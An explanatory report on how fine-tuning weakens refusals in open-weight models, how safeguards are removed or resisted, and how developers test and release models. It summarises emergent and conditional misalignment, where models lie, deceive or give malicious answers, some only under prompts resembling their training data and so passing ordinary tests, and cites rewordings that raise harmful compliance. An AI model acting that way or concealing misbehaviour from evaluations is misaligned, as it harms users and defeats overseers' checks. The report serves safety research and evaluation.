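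Later training also has no reason to preserve refusals. The training program computes its penalty from the new examples alone, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the penalty is the same whether or not the model would refuse one. Suppose a second penalty measured how badly the model handles harmful requests. After one small training step of size η, it would change by about

−η (g_new · g_refusal)

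Here each g lists how fast one penalty rises as each weight increases. If the two lists mostly agree in sign, the product in brackets is positive and the new training happens to strengthen refusals. If they mostly disagree, refusals get weaker, and nothing in the new data corrects this. Examples in which the assistant always starts answering immediately may well weaken refusals. General abilities are less at risk because the new examples still depend on them. For instance, a model needs grammar and some knowledge of food to predict a good answer about cooking.

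Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a model can lose its refusals and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using only harmless data, and 84 of these became much more willing to help with harmful requests. To test whether these models could still tell the two kinds of request apart, they built a simple classifier for each original model, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

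At the end of the user's request, the classifier still scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in all 138 models, including even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, the separation between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other models.

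The information that a request is harmful therefore seems to remain in the model, but its link to a refusal weakens. The experiment doesn't prove that this shift causes the loss, because a classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use. The classifiers were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources.

According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning made Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, comply with harmful requests 53.5 percentage points more often. Its accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by only 5.3 points, so the model had not simply become worse at everything.

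### How often harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. That year, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on innocuous, general instruction-following examples. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

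Cao and colleagues made a broader measurement on newer models. The table covers their 120 adapters, 15 for each model. Refusals count as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Parent model | Compliance before | Compliance after (range) | Adapters that weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% | 9 of 15 |
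| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7–23.6% | 4 of 15 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3–47.6% | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 0.7–35.8% | 7 of 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |

The other 18 models were full fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. All of them had weaker refusals, with compliance between 41% and 84%.

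Fine-tuning on general and coding instructions weakened refusals most, while arithmetic problems and medical exam questions usually left them intact. But arithmetic raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on school arithmetic, where Cao and colleagues saw none, so a developer can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset will preserve refusals.

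Chance also affects the result. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the examples, can produce quite different models. Cao and colleagues saw compliance differ by up to 26 points between such runs. In one of Fraser and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

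Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which did far less damage than training on the original answers. This suggests that the loss comes from new content or style rather than from fine-tuning itself. However, they call their models instruction-tuned but link to the base versions. If they did use base models, part of the rise in harmful answers could come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

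Those researchers made their own derivatives, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face and found smaller and less consistent losses. On average, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 4.9 points lower on safety than that model. Excluding the base model and one model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, the average loss was 3.3 points, and individual results ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better.

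Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than their parent on average, partly because one of them became too quick to refuse requests. That model, trained to call software tools, scored 18.5 points higher on safety than the parent, but its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests also rose by 29.7 points. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes, so their averages are not estimates for all models on Hugging Face.

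### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals is more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a different problem, in which a model trained on one narrow, flawed task began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. In the original tests, models trained on the same flawed code also did not behave this way if the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such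 as teaching.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it in both training runs. Larger models were generally more susceptible.

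Size is not a reliable guide, though. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite an experiment with other training data in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also found no clear relationship with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score for each behaviour is

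(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

| Model | Average score | Change in ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
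| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a less capable model makes more errors that look like misconduct. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because most of its layers use a different design from the other models' layers, and the adapters left part of that design untouched. Its score doesn't show that it would resist every kind of fine-tuning.

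The original eight questions can also miss changes. Training on insecure code produced, on average across the eight models, no misaligned answers to those questions, but the average score for discrimination rose to 0.18.

#### What might cause it

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke GPT-4o's internal signals into millions of components and identified the ones that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice. The component with the strongest effect was normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

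One explanation for why training on harmful answers can make a model misbehave more broadly is that pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Such training would strengthen the characters that would plausibly give harmful answers, along with the rest of their behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found components linked to such characters in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

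Lost refusals are not enough to explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version had.

Schreiber and Goldstein place more emphasis on the length of training. In their experiments, models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This is compatible with the idea of malicious characters, because continued training could strengthen them after the model has little left to learn from the task.

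### Models without refusals, and the case for them

Some people remove refusals deliberately, by training a model further or editing its weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. That is about 0.25% of the 2.56 million models on the site in February. The tags are a rough guide because uploaders can leave them out, and a tag doesn't show that the removal worked.

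Less restricted models have legitimate uses. Security teams have to analyse malicious code and reproduce attacks, and a cautious model may refuse to help. SiliconANGLE reported in *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because a commercial model had refused. Researchers also need such models for comparison. Wang and colleagues used them this way to test whether safety training affects emergent misalignment.

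Another argument for removing refusals is that some of them are political censorship. Someone who builds on a Qwen model may reasonably object to its refusals about Taiwan or the Uyghurs, which have nothing to do with preventing harm. But removing refusals does not necessarily remove the political slant of a model's answers, as the China Media Project found with modified DeepSeek models.

Critics reply that publishing such a model makes it available to everyone, including people with no legitimate purpose. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes several people on this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help defenders study vulnerabilities but sees a clear risk in releasing them freely. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI researcher Andy Arditi wants ways to customise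 models without removing almost all their restrictions.

Security work and research justify giving some people a less restricted model, but they don't require a public model that answers everything. Vetting users does take time, however, and may shut out small organisations that need help quickly. The objection to censorship supports a narrower change, since a developer could train a model to discuss Taiwan openly and still refuse to help with malware. Hugging Face's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company reportedly used unmodified GLM-5.2, which suggests that a model with ordinary refusals can be good enough for defence.

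### How to test a derivative

A developer who fine-tunes a model should compare it with its post-trained parent using the same requests and settings, because some parents already comply with many harmful requests. Ministral-8B, for example, complied with 24.3% of them before Cao and colleagues modified it.

The test needs three kinds of prompt: harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks that measure ability. Without the last two, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. Results on the ordinary tasks help distinguish a change in behaviour from a general loss of ability.

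Several details can make a derivative look safer than it is:

- **Reasoning.** Latif and colleagues judged the written reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse. Switching on the reasoning mode of four small Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe responses by 5.2 to 13.4 points, with no change to the weights.
- **Missing answers.** VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one test. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% among the answers it did give, but would drop to 11.7% if missing answers counted as safe.
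- **Wording.** Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form, and 91.5% in the most effective of the rewordings that Latif and colleagues tried.
- **Resemblance to the training data.** A model may misbehave only when a prompt looks like its fine-tuning examples.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Developers should therefore include test questions that match the fine-tuning data in format and subject.

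Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a test with 100 answers has a 66% chance (0.9959¹⁰⁰) of missing the problem. With 1,000 answers, the chance falls to 1.6%. Cao and colleagues suggest supplementing such tests with the parent model's classifier, which can rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating any answers. The classifier can't replace the tests because its scores can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

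### How to restore lost safeguards

The simplest remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. This requires saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and testing each one for both safety and task performance. If the best checkpoint is still unsafe, the developer can train again with a method that protects refusals. *RefusalGuard*, for example, limits how far fine-tuning can change the internal signals associated with refusing. When models were fine-tuned on arithmetic, it kept them much safer than ordinary adapters did, with competitive accuracy.

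A developer can also repair a finished model. Latif and colleagues did this for VibeThinker-3B with just 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. In each round, they made 30 slightly different copies of the model and used another model to score the copies' answers, with high scores for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. They then shifted the weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies, while pulling them back towards their starting values to protect other abilities.

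| | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the parent | 10.5% | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| VibeThinker-3B after repair | 9.9% | 92.5% |

The repair brought the unsafe rate back to about the parent model's level, and the repaired model solved one fewer mathematics problem. The result is promising, but it comes from a single training run on one model. The same AI judge scored both the training and the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

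Han and Takahashi compute a small correction once from the post-trained parent and add it to the weights of any derivative in the same family, which avoids retraining. For the Llama group, this raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost, with little effect on harmless requests or general ability. The Qwen derivatives also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off against unnecessary refusals and lost ability.

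Further fine-tuning can make a model with emergent misalignment pass ordinary tests without removing all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers in the standard test were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then passed the ordinary tests, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the instructions resembled its earlier coding data, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

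That remaining rate is low and may not matter much for a chatbot with few users, but a service that produces a million answers a day under similar instructions would give about 4,100 misaligned answers daily. If the developer still has the parent model's weights, fine-tuning them again on corrected data is safer than trying to remove the misalignment with further training.

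## What developers can do before releasing weights

Until the first outsider downloads the file, a developer can still change a model or decide not to publish it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. The paper starts from the premise that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes.

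Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text, train the model to resist later changes, modify a copy themselves to see how dangerous it could become, or release the model in stages.

### Filtering the pretraining text

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, whereas a filter removes documents before the model can learn from them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with expert biology that is harmless in itself but close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

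1. A program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training text. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier examines the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

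Because the first stage is a simple word search, the whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did no worse on tests of general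 knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtered models also held up well under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful text.

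Training for 10,000 steps is still a low barrier in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They leave open how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

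#### When the information is in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models received both further training and the abstract.

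This failure may matter less than it seems, because a person who has already found the right paper can read it without a model's help. But models increasingly search for sources and combine them. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and models with expert knowledge may likewise be better at it than models without. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this on large models.

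O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false facts about the filtered subjects. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them biology vocabulary.

#### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Specialised biological knowledge consists largely of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can filter out those documents and keep most of the other training data. Filtering works less well against general behaviour, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on rare facts.

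Hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Repairing a security flaw requires understanding how it works, and so does exploiting it. Removing everything useful to attackers from a model would also remove much of what makes it good at writing and checking code, which is one of its most valuable uses.

A model can also gain skill at building attacks after pretraining. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on a test of this skill. A stricter filter on the pretraining text would not have addressed the immediate cause of the increase, which was the further training.

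Filtering can have little measurable effect, even in biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology data wasn't reduced this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter probably matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it, so outsiders can't tell which details matter.

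### Tamper-resistant training

Another approach tries to adjust a finished model's weights so that later harmful training has little effect. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR. It looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

a × average of H(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated modification, and H is large if that model does well at harmful tasks. R is large if the unmodified model has lost useful abilities. The constants a and b set how much each term counts.

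Suppose both constants are 1. A model with H = 0.9 and R = 0.1 has a total of 1.0. A version with H = 0.3 and R = 0.3 has a total of 0.6, so the training program selects it, although it is slightly less able. Replacing all the weights with random numbers might reduce H to 0 but would make R so large that the program would reject the result.

TAR starts with a model that already has ordinary safeguards. It simulates attacks on the model, measures how harmful the results are, and changes the original weights to make those attacks less successful. It also keeps the model's internal signals on harmless text close to what they were.

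The definition of H mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The model learned to produce a very high loss in the first few steps of an attack, but then the attacker quickly recovered. Training the model to stay uncertain about the harmful material worked better because it held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

#### Early claims and later tests

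In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training in tests with up to 26 attacks. Developers of other defences have since claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues say that when other researchers test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

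*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, a badly damaged model could look dangerous because it agreed to everything, even if its answers were useless.

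They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model's worst score was above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable as models with 8 billion.

TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also greatly lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, from 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering. About 0.08 of that drop came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

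Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four defences hardly changed the average result of malicious tampering on two of the models. Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' abilities but still left them easy to misuse. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

A further experiment by Hossain and colleagues helps explain why the original studies reported better results. They tuned a defence called Booster against a much weaker attack, which cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way left a score of at least 0.82. A defence can therefore look excellent if its developers test it only against the kind of attack it was tuned against.

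Some of these methods may still offer a modest benefit to developers who want to adapt a model without accidentally weakening its refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, one defended Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version.

#### The best results of 2026

The most promising recent method is PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Simulating a long attack before every defensive update would take too much compute, so PATCHER simulates one, records how far the attack moved each weight, and reuses that record many times.

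Suppose a simulated attack moves one weight from 0.20 to 0.26. PATCHER records the difference, δ = +0.06. If later defensive training changes the weight to 0.22, the program tests the model with that weight at both 0.22 and 0.28. It does this for all the weights at once and minimises

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the penalty for failing to give safe answers. With α set to 0.5, safety before and after the simulated attack count equally. This took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

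The table shows the share of the harmful prompts in AdvBench that a small Qwen model answered harmfully after malicious fine-tuning. That share depended on how closely the attacker's data resembled the data used in PATCHER's simulations.

| Attacker's training data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same collection | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
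| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The first two rows show large improvements, and the model could still learn arithmetic from later fine-tuning. Replacing PATCHER's recorded attack with a newly simulated one every 200 steps, instead of every 1,000, lowered the 18.2% to 8.8%. PATCHER also made the model harder to trick with adversarial prompts, although the model was not trained for that.

The third row is the main reason for caution, because a developer cannot know what data an attacker will use. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Most experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and the main results come from one standard attack setup rather than a search for the strongest attack. No outside group seems to have tested PATCHER yet. Because independent tests weakened the claims for earlier methods, these figures are better evidence of progress than of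 dependable protection.

### Testing the worst case before release

Ordinary safety tests measure a model as its developer releases it, but an attacker can modify it before using it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore modified the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as a well-equipped attacker might, to see whether it would reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

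Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first reduced the model's refusals to almost zero with little loss of general ability, which confirmed that refusals alone would not stop such an attacker. Then they tried to make the model as capable as possible in the two fields.

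They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
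| Biology, four tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

Training for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model had not refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

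OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

#### Objections to the study

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same further training as gpt-oss, so those models' worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk.

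Other limitations could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker could get more from the model than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also measured harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

Outside scrutiny was also limited. Because the fine-tuning took so many resources, OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. One assessor, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which left room to improve the existing tests but not for a long independent study.

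If developers judge each release only by how much danger it adds, small increases can accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose developers accept any new open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing one. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

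A test before release can prevent a serious mistake, but it can't establish a permanent upper limit on what people will do with the model. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models and tools of mid-2025, and people can combine the same weights with better tools and training methods for years afterwards.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also let a few people use a model before giving everyone the weights. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would use the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its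 reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to its model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It planned to widen access gradually and reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It also launched Open Source Shield, a programme to check selected open-source projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to the model for defence.

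By late August, before the weights were due for release, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. People could use GLM-5.3 this way while Z.ai could still watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. Unlike the researchers Meta approved to receive LLaMA, these early users had no weight file to pass on.

#### What two weeks could achieve

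The delay gave Z.ai time to correct problems before anyone had a permanent copy. If the tests had gone badly, it could have extended the delay or kept the weights private. This is the most valuable part of a staged release, but only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before it had finished testing, which may have made a longer delay harder.

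The partners could also use the time to find and fix flaws in their software. Two weeks is short for this, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Even a well-organised effort could probably fix only the most urgent of these before the release.

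Vetted partners can find technical faults and estimate how much a model helps with attacks, but they are unlikely to show how criminals would use it because they have little reason to behave like attackers. Opening a hosted version to a wider public would reveal more about actual misuse, provided the developer monitors it closely and leaves enough time to respond.

After the release, Z.ai's checks on users and requests would apply only on its own service. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the public weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require registration for their most capable cybersecurity models. This gives the companies lasting control, but many people who could use such models for defence have to apply or do without.

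Some techniques could in principle give developers options between hosting a model and fully releasing it. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to approved hardware, but that hardware has to be specialised. It could also publish the model in an encrypted form that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but Casper and colleagues report that existing systems for this can handle only tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth of the size of a 7-billion-weight model.

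### How mature the measures are

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer. The counts below cover only what the developers reported doing.

| Measure | Families that reported it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 | Usable for some specialised knowledge, but results vary |
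| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | Experimental |
| Testing a maliciously modified copy | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) | Usable, but without an agreed standard |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | Early access for selected users is ready; the more technical methods are experimental |

Not all six developers in the first row describe filtering pretraining text. Some mention only selecting safer data for later training, the effects of which are less likely to survive modification. Since the survey, at least one of these developers, Z.ai, has tried a staged release, with GLM-5.3.

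Developers can use hosted early access and worst-case tests now, because neither depends on an unsolved research problem. The main obstacles are cost, time and reluctance to delay a product. Filtering takes more planning, because developers have to decide before pretraining what to remove, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Tamper-resistant training is worth adding if it does little harm to a model's abilities, but no current method is reliable enough to justify releasing weights that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

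## What harm modified open models have done

The longest-documented harm from modified open models is sexual imagery. People have fine-tuned image generators to depict child sexual abuse and to create nude images of adults without their consent, and watchdogs have counted such images since 2023. Open language models became much better at hacking in 2026, and AI-assisted attacks have increased, but public evidence rarely shows which model an attacker used or whether it had been modified.

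### The marginal-risk test

A criminal who used an open model might have managed just as well with a closed model or an older tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Their test asks four main questions:

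1. Who might use the model to harm whom, and how?
2. How common is this harm already, and what defences limit it?
3. What does the open model add, compared with closed models and tools such as search engines?
4. How hard is the addition to defend against?

The analyst must also state the assumptions behind the answers. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to published research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk.

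Suppose criminals would carry out 1,000 successful attacks a month without an open model, but carry out 1,100 with it available. They use the model in 400 of those attacks, but its release has added only 100. Blaming the model for all 400 would overstate its effect fourfold, because criminals would have carried out 300 of them anyway.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the model had not been released. Analysts can compare the months before and after a release, but the comparison is misleading if a strong closed model appeared at about the same time, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

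### How far open models trail closed ones

How much harm an open model adds depends partly on what closed models could already do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

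AISI matches each open model with the closed model closest in performance and counts the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model on both kinds of test AISI used.

| | Separate tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | Solve 70 problems in areas such as web security and cryptography | Carry out a whole attack after getting initial access |
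| Difficulty | From technical beginner (18 tasks) to expert (8 tasks) | The main network needs 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert |
| Attempts | 5 per task | 10 runs |
| Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which probably lowered their scores slightly.

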